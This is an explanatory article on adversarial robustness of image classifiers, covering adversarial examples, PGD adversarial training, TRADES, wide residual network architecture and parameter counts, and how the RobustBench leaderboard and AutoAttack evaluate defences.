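# Adversarial robustness of wide residual networks: the benchmark results and the generalisation theory

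## What does it mean for an image classifier to be robust, and how is a robust one trained?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone makes small, deliberate changes to its inputs. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which take the pixel values of a picture, score each class on a fixed list, and predict the class with the highest score. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which compute the scores in a series of layers. Training on labelled pictures sets the weights, the numbers that govern those layers.

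Such networks can classify new pictures very well and still get them wrong after a tiny change. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that for every network and every sample they studied, they could find a hardly perceptible change that led to a wrong answer. They named the altered inputs adversarial examples. The usual example, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats, is a pair of photographs that look identical to people, one of which a network labels "panda" and the other something else. The problem is older than deep networks. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces early instances to 1988 and to attacks on simple spam filters in 2004.

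An adversarial example is a picture altered by changes computed to make a network mislabel it, rather than by random noise. Szegedy and colleagues added such heavy random noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and the network still labelled about half of them correctly. Changes roughly a sixteenth as large, but computed for that network, reduced its accuracy to zero.

### What the attacker may do, and how to keep score

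Measuring robustness to small changes requires a threat model, which specifies the changes an attacker may make and what the attacker is assumed to know. The standard setting uses CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, for a total of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The attacker may change each number by at most 8.

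Researchers usually rescale pixel values to lie between 0 and 1, so the limit becomes 8/255, or about 0.031. If $\delta$ is the list of changes, the condition is $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, where the l-infinity norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the size of the largest single change. The set of all permitted changes is the l-infinity ball of radius 8/255, which is a cube. On the original scale of 0 to 255, a mid-grey value of 128 can become anything from 120 to 136. To a person, the result looks like the original with at most a faint grain, and the cat is still easy to recognise. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the standard public leaderboard for robustness, uses limits intended to leave the true label of every image unchanged.

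They also assume a white-box attacker, who knows everything about the network, including its weights. Real attackers often know much less, but NIST defends the assumption as a way to test against the worst case. The ball is also a simplification, since it excludes rotations, large colour shifts and many other changes. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small changes of this kind necessary but not sufficient.

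Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy would ideally be the share it classifies correctly under every change in the ball. Checking every change is infeasible for large networks, so researchers report the share still classified correctly under the strongest attack they tried. A stronger attack can lower this figure but not raise it. Robust accuracy also cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can leave an image unchanged.

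Clean and robust accuracy can differ widely. On the leaderboard of Croce and colleagues, an ordinarily trained wide residual network (the type of classifier that fills most of the table) has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.00%. A program that answered "cat" for every picture would score 10% on both measures, so it would be more robust than this network. The top entry, a larger network of the same type trained for robustness, has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%.

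### One attack step on two pixels

Finding a harmful change is an optimisation problem. Training relies on a loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the correct label, and on its gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. An attacker can compute the same kind of gradient for the pixels instead and then move the pixels so that the loss goes up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed doing so in one step,

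$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $x$ is the image, $y$ its label, $\theta$ the weights and $L$ the loss. Only the sign of the gradient matters here. Every pixel has its own allowance of $\varepsilon$, and the attacker saves nothing by using less than all of it.

A linear classifier might score two-pixel pictures with $s = 3x_1 - 2x_2$, where a positive score means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". A picture of a cat with pixel values $x = (0.50,\ 0.70)$ scores $1.50 - 1.40 = 0.10$, so the classifier labels it correctly. The usual logistic loss for a cat, $\log(1 + e^{-s})$, is 0.644, and its gradient with respect to the two pixels is about $(-1.43,\ 0.95)$. The signs of the gradient are $(-1, +1)$, so darkening the first pixel and brightening the second increases the loss. A full step of 8/255 in these directions gives $x' = (0.469,\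 0.731)$. The score falls to $-0.057$, the loss rises to 0.722, and the classifier now labels the picture "dog", although neither pixel has moved by more than about 3% of its range.

For a linear classifier this step is the worst possible one, and it shifts the score by exactly $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, here $0.0314 \times 5 = 0.157$. That sum grows with the number of inputs, so with 3,072 inputs and weights of size 2.5 each, the same invisible step moves the score by about 241. If the attacker chose the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would cancel and the typical shift would be around 4. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same effect to occur, which would explain why random noise does little harm while a computed change does a lot.

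### Adversarial training

The obvious remedy is to train on adversarial examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave this idea the form that most later methods start from. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the expected loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the expected *worst* loss within the ball small:

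$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\ x+\delta,\ y)\Big].$$

The attacker looks for the permitted change that gives the inner maximum, while the trainer adjusts the network's weights to minimise the resulting loss. In practice, the trainer replaces the expectation with an average over the training images. If the worst-case loss on an image were close to zero, no permitted change could alter the prediction, so the formula describes protection against every attack limited to those changes, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Trainers can only approximate this, because no one can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network.

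The usual approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which replaces the one big step with several small ones. A single step of training goes as follows. The trainer draws a batch of images and gives each a random starting change $\delta^{(0)}$ inside the ball. Then, several times over, the trainer computes the gradient at the current altered image, moves each pixel value by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign, and cuts back whatever has left the ball:

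$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,\ x+\delta^{(t)},\ y)\Big).$$

This clipping is the projection step of the attack. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 within a limit of 8, on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. On the two-pixel classifier, four such steps from the unaltered picture would reach the corner of the ball, and the clipping would undo the remaining three. In a deep network, the gradient changes direction as the image changes, and the later steps can follow it. After the last step, the trainer holds the altered images fixed and updates the weights by ordinary gradient descent on their loss, using the original labels. Each update changes the network slightly, so the trainer runs the attack afresh on the next batch.

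This last update needs justification because the worst $\delta$ itself depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, shows that the gradient taken at the maximiser gives a descent direction for the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the maximiser is exact. Neither condition quite holds here, because common network layers have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues relied on the observation that the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

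They also had evidence that PGD solves the inner problem reasonably well. For a handful of images, they restarted it from 100,000 random points each, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but granted that rare, isolated points with higher loss might exist. At the full limit of 8, networks trained on single-step examples instead of PGD examples fitted the examples they were trained on but had no robustness to PGD.

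Their best CIFAR-10 network, a residual network widened ten times, had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under the single-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Adversarial training also takes more computing time, because seven attack steps and one weight update need about eight forward and backward passes through the network, while ordinary training needs one.

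### TRADES: putting a weight on robustness

The min-max objective contains no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, added one. They began by splitting the errors a network makes under attack into two groups: images it gets wrong anyway, and images it gets right but that lie so close to the boundary between classes that a permitted change carries them across. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each:

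$$L\big(f(x),\, y\big)\ +\ \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x),\, f(x')\big).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's output on the clean image and $f(x')$ is its output on an attacked copy (the paper writes $1/\lambda$ for $\beta$). The first term is the ordinary loss. The second penalises disagreement between the two outputs, whatever the label. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes the second term as the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions) between the label probabilities for the clean image and those for an altered one. PGD is again used to search for the altered image that maximises this divergence. The search has to start slightly away from the clean image, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean image itself.

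The weight $\beta$ sets the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. When $\beta$ is zero, TRADES is ordinary training. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the second term dominates, and the surest way to make that term zero is to give every picture the same answer. Zhang and colleagues give an artificial example in which clean accuracy and robustness conflict completely. The input is a single number, and the correct label flips at every interval of length $\varepsilon$. The classifier that is always right on clean inputs is wrong on every attacked one. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, whether the inputs are clean or attacked, and no classifier does better under attack.

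The trade-off between accuracy and robustness is less severe on real images, but it remains. The following results are for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031, under a 20-step PGD attack.

| Weight β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds only 6 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by about 5, a much worse trade-off. On a wide residual network with $\beta = 6$, Zhang and colleagues reached 84.92% clean and 56.61% robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' network reached 87.30% clean accuracy and 47.04% robust accuracy against the same attack.

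### Measured and certified robustness

All of these robust accuracies are measured by attacking the network, and when one attack fails, another might still succeed. For example, the developers of the TRADES network found a robust accuracy of 56.61% with 20 steps of PGD and nearly the same, 56.43%, with 1,000 steps. Croce and colleagues list the network at 53.08% after testing it with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four different attacks.

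A classifier is certifiably robust on an image if there is a proof that no change in the ball alters its prediction. Some methods determine this exactly by turning the network into a system of constraints for a solver to search. Others compute an outer envelope of all the outputs that permitted changes could produce and check that the correct class scores highest everywhere inside it. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, survey these methods and note that they do not always scale to large convolutional networks. The envelopes also include outputs that no permitted change can produce, so many safe images are not certified.

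The true robust accuracy therefore lies between the certified share, a lower bound, and the measured share, an upper bound. The gap can be large, especially if the network was not trained for certification. Such training has tended to reduce accuracy greatly: in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, a network trained with a provable defence classified only 27.07% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. For this reason, RobustBench ranks models by measured robustness, so its numbers are upper bounds.

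### The robust generalisation gap

A network may resist attacks on the images it trained on and still succumb on new ones. The robust generalisation gap is the difference:

$$\text{gap} = \text{robust accuracy on training images} - \text{robust accuracy on new images}.$$

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, showed how wide the gap between training and test accuracy under attack can be. They trained a wide residual network adversarially on CIFAR-10 until it classified the training images correctly even under attack. Its accuracy on attacked test images was 47%, about 50 points lower than on attacked training images. Clean test accuracy was about 87%, so most of the failure to generalise was specific to attacked images. The gap was small on MNIST, a simpler dataset of handwritten digits. The gap also depends on when training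 stops, since Rice and colleagues found that robust accuracy on new images eventually falls while the training loss is still improving.

Part of the gap may come from the data rather than the network. Schmidt and colleagues analysed an artificial problem with two classes, each a round Gaussian cloud of points in $d$ dimensions, set up so that one labelled example is enough for a clean error of at most 1%. For robustness to changes of a fixed size $\varepsilon$, they proved that every learning algorithm, whatever its architecture, needs a number of examples that grows at least like $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$. With fewer, its expected robust error is close to one half, no better than always giving the same answer. Photographs are not Gaussian clouds, and the theorem gives no figure for CIFAR-10, but it shows that learning to classify robustly can take far more data than learning to classify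 clean inputs. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images may be too few for a standard convolutional network to learn to classify robustly.

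## What is a wide residual network, and why is robust training tested on it?

Mądry et al., Zhang et al. and Schmidt et al. all ran their main CIFAR-10 experiments on wide residual networks. These are convolutional networks, which represent an image as a stack of channels, each a grid with one number per position in the image. The input has three channels, for red, green and blue. A 3×3 convolution computes each number in an output channel as a weighted sum over the 3×3 patch around that position in all the input channels. The weights are the same at every position, so a convolution with $a$ input channels and $b$ output channels has $9ab$ weights.

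### The residual block

A residual network groups its convolutions into blocks, and each block adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F(x_l,\, W_l).$$

Here $x_l$ is the input to block $l$, $W_l$ stands for the block's weights, and $F$ is the correction. In most of the networks discussed here, $F$ consists of two 3×3 convolutions. Before each one, batch normalisation rescales every channel to a standard mean and spread over the current batch of images, and a function called ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A path called the shortcut carries the unchanged copy of $x_l$ to the addition.

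The shortcut solved a problem that had limited the depth of networks. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained plain networks without shortcuts on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The 18-layer network misclassified 27.94% of the validation images and the 34-layer network 28.54%. The deeper network also had the higher error on its training images, so overfitting could not be the cause. It could have matched the shallower network by copying its layers and using the remaining ones to pass the signal on unchanged, but training failed to find weights that did this. A residual block makes passing the signal on unchanged easy to learn, because training only has to push the weights of $F$ towards zero. With shortcuts and no additional weights, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%, against 27.88%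 for the 18-layer network.

The same researchers gave an algebraic account a few months later. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, applied the block formula repeatedly, from block $l$ to a later block $m$, and then differentiated the loss $L$:

$$x_m = x_l + \sum_{i=l}^{m-1} F(x_i, W_i), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_l} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_m}\left(1 + \frac{\partial}{\partial x_l}\sum_{i=l}^{m-1} F(x_i, W_i)\right).$$

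The 1 in the brackets comes from the shortcuts, which carry the gradient from block $m$ back to block $l$ without passing it through any weights. Early blocks therefore receive a usable training signal even when the weights in between are tiny. If every shortcut multiplied its input by 0.5, the 1 would become 0.5 to the power of the number of blocks, or about $6 \times 10^{-17}$ in a 110-layer network with 54 blocks.

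Kaiming He and colleagues tested changes to the shortcuts on CIFAR-10. With intact shortcuts, the 110-layer network had a test error of 6.61%. With halved shortcuts, it did not train properly and its error stayed above 20%. Halving the corrections as well reduced the error only to 12.35%. Putting a small learned convolution on each shortcut gave an error of 12.22%. That network can represent everything the original can, but its training error was also higher, which suggests that it is harder to optimise. It is less clear why plain networks, which have no shortcuts, fail. He and colleagues found in their 2015 experiments that gradients in plain networks had a healthy size, thanks to batch normalisation, and conjectured that these networks converge extremely slowly.

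### More channels instead of more layers

By 2016 residual networks had passed a thousand layers, but each further fraction of a percent of accuracy required nearly doubling the depth. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Wide Residual Networks*, suspected that the shortcut around each block was partly responsible. The gradient can flow through the shortcut, so nothing forces the block to learn anything useful, and a very deep network may contain many blocks that contribute little. Zagoruyko and Komodakis kept the block and multiplied its number of channels by a widening factor $k$.

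The number of weights grows in proportion to the number of blocks but with the square of the widening factor $k$, because a widened convolution has $k$ times as many input and output channels. Even so, a wide network was more accurate than a much deeper one with a similar number of weights. On CIFAR-10, a network with 1,001 layers and 10.2 million weights had an error of 4.92%, while a 16-layer network with eight times the original width and 11.0 million weights had an error of 4.27%. A 28-layer network with ten times the original width had an error of 4.00%.

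Making the network wider or deeper did not always help. At 28 layers, increasing $k$ from 10 to 12 raised the CIFAR-10 error slightly, from 4.17% to 4.33% (with different image preprocessing). With $k = 8$, a 40-layer network did worse than a 22-layer one.

Wide networks are also faster, because graphics processors can compute the channels of one layer in parallel but must compute the layers in sequence. Zagoruyko and Komodakis found that a 40-layer network with $k = 4$ trained eight times faster than the 1,001-layer network, which was no more accurate in their comparison. This speed matters even more in adversarial training, which takes several times as much computation as standard training.

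### Reading the name and counting the weights

The name WRN-*d*-*k* gives the depth $d$ and the widening factor $k$. After an initial convolution with 16 output channels, the network has three stages of $n$ blocks each. The stages work on grids of 32×32, 16×16 and 8×8 positions and have $16k$, $32k$ and $64k$ channels. Two convolutions per block make $6n$ in total. The depth also includes the initial convolution and three 1×1 convolutions, which sit on the shortcut at the start of each stage. The number of channels changes there, so an unchanged copy of the input no longer fits. Hence

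$$d = 6n + 4.$$

For WRN-28-10 this gives $n = (28-4)/6 = 4$ blocks per stage, with 160, 320 and 640 channels in the three stages. If a stage has $v$ input channels and $w$ output channels, its first convolution has $9vw$ weights, the shortcut convolution has $vw$, and each of the other $2n-1$ convolutions has $9w^2$. The stage therefore has $10vw + 9(2n-1)w^2$ weights in total, which is $10vw + 63w^2$ for $n = 4$.

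| Part of WRN-28-10 | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Initial convolution | 9 × 3 × 16 | 432 |
| First stage | 10 × 16 × 160 + 63 × 160² | 1,638,400 |
| Second stage | 10 × 160 × 320 + 63 × 320² | 6,963,200 |
| Third stage | 10 × 320 × 640 + 63 × 640² | 27,852,800 |
| Batch normalisation | 2 × 8,976 channels | 17,952 |
| Final layer | 640 × 10 + 10 | 6,410 |
| Total | | 36,479,194 |

The final layer averages each of the 640 channels and turns these averages into ten class scores. The total number of parameters matches the 36.5 million that Zagoruyko and Komodakis report. About three quarters of the parameters are in the third stage, which has the smallest grid and the most channels.

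The same arithmetic applies to the larger networks in the robustness literature. WRN-94-16, which tops the leaderboard, has about ten times as many parameters as WRN-28-10.

| Network | Blocks per stage | Blocks in total | Channels in the three stages | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 4 | 12 | 160, 320, 640 | 36.5 million |
| WRN-34-10 | 5 | 15 | 160, 320, 640 | 46.2 million |
| WRN-70-16 | 11 | 33 | 256, 512, 1,024 | 266.8 million |
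| WRN-94-16 | 15 | 45 | 256, 512, 1,024 | 365.9 million |

### Does robust training need a large network?

Zagoruyko and Komodakis were interested in clean accuracy. The argument for using their networks in robust training came from Mądry and colleagues, who pointed out that a robust classifier has to learn a more complicated decision boundary. An ordinary classifier must separate the training images of different classes, while a robust one must separate the whole cubes of permitted changes around those images. A boundary that separates the images may still cut through many of the cubes. A more complicated boundary needs a network with more capacity, meaning one that can represent more complicated functions.

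Mądry and colleagues first tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using a very small convolutional network whose size they doubled repeatedly. The smallest networks could learn the digits from clean images, but when they were trained on PGD examples instead, they gave the same answer for every image.

They compared a narrow residual network on CIFAR-10 with a copy ten times as wide, which has roughly a hundred times as many weights by the formula above.

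| Training images | Test images | Narrow | Ten times wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 92.7% | 95.2% |
| Clean | Single-step attack | 27.5% | 32.7% |
| Clean | PGD | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| PGD | Clean | 79.4% | 87.3% |
| PGD | Single-step attack | 51.7% | 56.1% |
| PGD | PGD | 43.7% | 45.8% |

Under PGD training, the wider network gained 7.9 points of clean accuracy but only 2.1 points of robust accuracy against PGD. Its fit to the training attacks improved far more, with the average loss on those adversarial examples falling from 1.11 for the narrow network to 0.0218 for the wide one. These losses are equivalent to always giving the correct class a probability of 33% and 98%, respectively. The wide network therefore fitted almost all the attacks it saw in training, but most of that success did not carry over to new images. The experiment supports the claim that a small network cannot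 fit the training attacks. It is much weaker evidence that size alone produces robustness on the test set, and it compares only two networks.

Mądry and colleagues also stated that "capacity alone helps", by which they meant that a larger network resists single-step attacks better even after ordinary training. The second row of the table supports this, but the third row shows that little of this resistance remains under a stronger attack. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) similarly found that wider layers improved a network's defence against attacks that follow the gradient of the loss, but gave no protection against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which works directly on the difference between the scores of the correct class and a wrong one. Mądry and colleagues' wide PGD-trained network did withstand a version of that attack about as well as ordinary PGD, with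 robust accuracy of 46.8% and 45.8% respectively. They did not report the narrow network's accuracy under that version, so the result does not show how much the width contributed.

### How WRN-34-10 became the common test bed

The wide network in this experiment had five blocks per stage and a widening factor of 10, which makes it a WRN-34-10. Zhang and colleagues stated that they used the same architecture when they introduced TRADES, so their gain of almost ten points over Mądry and colleagues under the same attack could not come from a larger network.

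Later methods kept the same architecture. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020), which proposes a modified form of TRADES, trained a WRN-34-10 with the same weight $\beta$ as TRADES for a fair comparison. The published TRADES results were still not directly comparable, because the TRADES evaluation had started PGD from a random point, contrary to the description in its paper. The 2020 paper therefore retested the published TRADES network alongside its own. The leaderboard now lists 53.51% for the modified method and 53.08% for TRADES. If the architectures had also differed, such a small difference could not have been attributed to the training method.

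In RobustBench's April 2026 leaderboard for CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit, 74 of the 98 entries use a wide residual network, including all of the top 21. The 98 exclude the ordinarily trained reference network. The 74 include networks with modified blocks and combinations of a wide residual network with other components. Without these, 64 remain, 14 of them in the top 21.

| Architecture | Entries | Lowest and highest robust accuracy |
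|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 22 | 0.26% to 62.83% |
| WRN-28-10 | 21 | 0.00% to 67.73% |
| WRN-70-16 | 13 | 57.14% to 71.07% |
| WRN-34-20 | 7 | 53.42% to 58.09% |
| Other wide residual networks | 11 | 41.44% to 73.71% |
| Other residual networks | 19 | 0.28% to 62.79% |
| XCiT (a transformer) | 3 | 56.14% to 57.58% |
| Other convolutional networks | 2 | 7.40% to 32.64% |

The ranges in the first two rows are the best evidence that the table does not rank architectures. WRN-28-10 is almost at the top with one training method and has no robustness with another.

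### Comparability and habit

A shared architecture lets researchers compare training methods, which is why Croce and colleagues made the leaderboard searchable by architecture. Among the WRN-34-10 entries trained without additional images, robust accuracy rises from 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network to 53.08% for TRADES and 58.04% for the best later method. The architecture is the same in each case, so it cannot account for the 14-point difference. Newcomers can also reuse published networks and settings, which saves a lot when one training run is expensive.

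The drawback of using a shared network is that findings may apply only to that network. Croce and colleagues noted that researchers had tested new attacks so often on the published networks of Mądry and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues that some attacks may have overfitted to those two. Training methods could overfit in the same way if their developers tune them on one architecture for years.

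The dominance of wide residual networks in the table does not establish that they are the best choice either. Of the 24 entries without one, 13 are residual networks with only 18 layers, so the table contains few serious competitors of similar size. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, which RobustBench lists with three networks and 10 million synthetic training images, scored higher with ResNeSt-152, a residual network of a different design (62.79%), than with WRN-34-10 (60.27%). The two networks differ in more than their width, so this does not prove the other design better, but it suggests that researchers had reasons to test other designs more than most of them did.

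*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports a transformer with 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack. The top entry in the April 2026 table, which does not include this transformer, has 73.71%. One wide residual network in the table has a higher AutoAttack figure, 75.28%, but a further attack reduced it to 73.10%. The paper's experiments also show how using the same training recipe for different architectures can favour the established one. With stochastic gradient descent, the usual optimiser for wide residual networks, the paper's smaller transformer reached a clean accuracy of only 75.06%, which would have given a researcher good reason to drop it. With another optimiser, Lion, it reached 94.35%, while the switch to Lion barely changed the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10, from 67.31% to 67.42%.

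## How does RobustBench score a model, and when is the score too high?

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed adversarial defences that later research showed to be ineffective. Papers that break defences now tend to break eight or more, because researchers rarely consider breaking just one to be a research result.

Croce and colleagues built RobustBench because developers often overestimated the robustness of their own defences. There were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and it was unclear which methods worked. The maintainers therefore run the same strong attacks on every network, and their results can be far from what the developers reported. For k-winners-take-all, a defence published at a leading conference in 2020, the developers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. The standard attacks reduced it to 18.50%, and a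 further attack to 7.40%. Four other published defences in the table have a robust accuracy below 2%.

### How a defence can stop an attack without being robust

Most attacks follow the gradient, so a defence can defeat them by making the gradient useless. The two-pixel classifier used earlier scores a picture with $s = 3x_1 - 2x_2$ and gives the cat at $(0.50,\ 0.70)$ a score of 0.10. Suppose its developer rounds each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 0.02 before computing the score. A tiny change to a pixel then almost always leaves the score unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays at its starting point because it has no direction to follow.

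The classifier is no safer than before, because the altered picture $(0.469,\ 0.731)$ rounds to $(0.46,\ 0.74)$, which scores $-0.10$ and is therefore still labelled "dog". The harmful change still exists, but the gradient no longer leads to it. Researchers call this gradient masking.

An attacker who knows about the rounding can get around it by computing the score with the rounding in place, but computing the gradient as if the rounding step returned its input unchanged. The signs of the gradient are then $(-1, +1)$ again, and a single step of 8/255 succeeds. This technique is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Attacks like this one, designed to defeat a particular defence, are called adaptive attacks.

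### The admission rules

Adaptive attacks take time and expertise, and they are hard to standardise because each one depends on the defence. Croce and colleagues instead set three rules to admit only networks on which standard attacks should work.

The network must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to its input. Rounding the pixels breaks this rule. Without gradients, the only standard attacks left are weaker ones that use only the network's outputs. Croce and colleagues knew of no defence that achieved competitive robustness merely by having zero gradients over much of the input space, so they expected the rule to exclude little of value.

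The network must also be deterministic, so that the same image always produces the same output. Random noise inside a network makes each gradient a noisy estimate. Attackers usually average the gradient over many random draws, but this is not always enough. Randomness also makes robust accuracy ambiguous, because the network may classify the same altered image correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next.

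The last rule excludes networks that run an optimisation loop for each image they classify, such as defences that first search for a cleaned-up version of the image. An attacker would have to compute the gradient through every step of that search, which takes a great deal of computation or does not work at all. Testing such a defence usually requires an attack with a loss function written by hand for it.

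The rules exclude bad methods but also some useful ones, such as those that use randomness to produce robustness certificates. Croce and colleagues acknowledged that the restrictions could bias the leaderboard and promised to lift them once reliable standard tests exist for the excluded types. They considered reliable scores more important than opening the leaderboard to every defence.

Developers must also publish a paper and share the network's weights with the maintainers, who repeat the evaluation. The maintainers may temporarily list a network without its weights, but they mark the result as unverified.

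### AutoAttack, one attack at a time

The standard test is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in a fixed order with fixed settings, so the developer of a defence cannot weaken it, even by accident, by choosing a poor step size. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) calculated how many forward and backward passes through the network each attack needs for an image that withstands it.

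| Attack | Method | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy loss | PGD that adjusts its own step size, for 100 steps | 200 |
| APGD with DLR loss | The same, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn | 1,800 |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest change that reaches a given wrong class, again for nine classes | 2,727 |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes in square patches, without using gradients | 5,000 |

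APGD starts with the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss, which depends on the probability the network gives the correct class. An attack that uses this loss can fail when the network's scores are large. Suppose a network gives its three leading classes the scores 30, 20 and 10, and the first class is correct. If the developer multiplies all scores by 20, every prediction stays the same, but the probability of the correct class is now so close to 1 that single-precision arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero. The attack then stops working, although the network is no more robust.

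The difference of logits ratio, or DLR, avoids this problem. If $z_y$ is the score of the correct class and $z_{(1)} \ge z_{(2)} \ge z_{(3)}$ are the three highest scores, then

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

The numerator is the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. In the example, the DLR is $-(30-20)/(30-10) = -0.5$. Multiplying the scores by 20 gives $-200/400$, which is the same number. AutoAttack uses a variant that replaces the highest-scoring wrong class with a chosen one and adjusts the denominator slightly. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes, so the attack tries them all.

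APGD searches inside the ball for a point with high loss, while FAB searches for the nearest point with a different label and succeeds if that point lies within the limit. Square Attack serves as a check on the other three attacks because it uses no gradients and so is unaffected by gradient masking.

Each attack runs only on the images that have withstood all the previous ones. An image therefore counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly to begin with and all four attacks fail. If $\delta_i^{(a)}$ is the change that attack $a$ finds for image $x_i$, the robust accuracy on $n$ test images is

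$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i)=y_i\big]\ \prod_{a=1}^{4}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta_i^{(a)})=y_i\big],$$

where $f$ gives the predicted class and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A single failure makes the whole product zero.

The instructions for Croce and colleagues' software demonstrate the procedure on 50 images, using only the two APGD attacks. The network classifies 46 of the 50 correctly. APGD with cross-entropy fools it on 19 of these, which leaves 27. APGD with the DLR loss then fools it on one more, so its accuracy under attack is 26 out of 50, or 52%. Plain PGD gave 58% on the same images.

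Scoring each image by its worst result across several attacks gives a lower robust accuracy than any single attack does, because different attacks succeed on different images. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured this overlap on an adversarially trained 34-layer residual network. PGD caused wrong answers on 56.55% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and the Carlini–Wagner attack did so on 56.28%. Both attacks succeeded on 54.71% of the images, so at least one succeeded on 58.12%. Reporting either attack alone would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by more than 1.5 percentage points.

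The test takes a lot of computation. The top network in the table has 7,371 robust images, and each needs 9,727 passes, for a total of about 72 million passes through a network with 366 million parameters.

### What the columns mean

For each network, the leaderboard lists the clean accuracy, the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other evaluation the maintainers have accepted. Networks are ranked by their best known robust accuracy. Anyone may submit a stronger attack, and Croce and colleagues encourage this, partly so that developers do not tune their defences to AutoAttack.

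Another column flags AutoAttack results that may be unreliable. The software raises the flag when Square Attack lowers the robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the other three attacks have finished. Square Attack uses only the network's outputs, so it should not do better than attacks with full access to the network. If it does, something is probably wrong with the gradients. Croce and colleagues introduced the flag because of k-winners-take-all, where Square Attack lowered the robust accuracy by over ten points after the gradient attacks had finished. A further run of Square Attack, with 30 restarts, exposed the remaining weakness. Many older entries have "unknown" in this column.

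The extra-data column marks networks trained on additional real images, which give a clear advantage in both clean and robust accuracy. Synthetic images do not count, so the top entry has no mark even though it was trained on 300 million of them.

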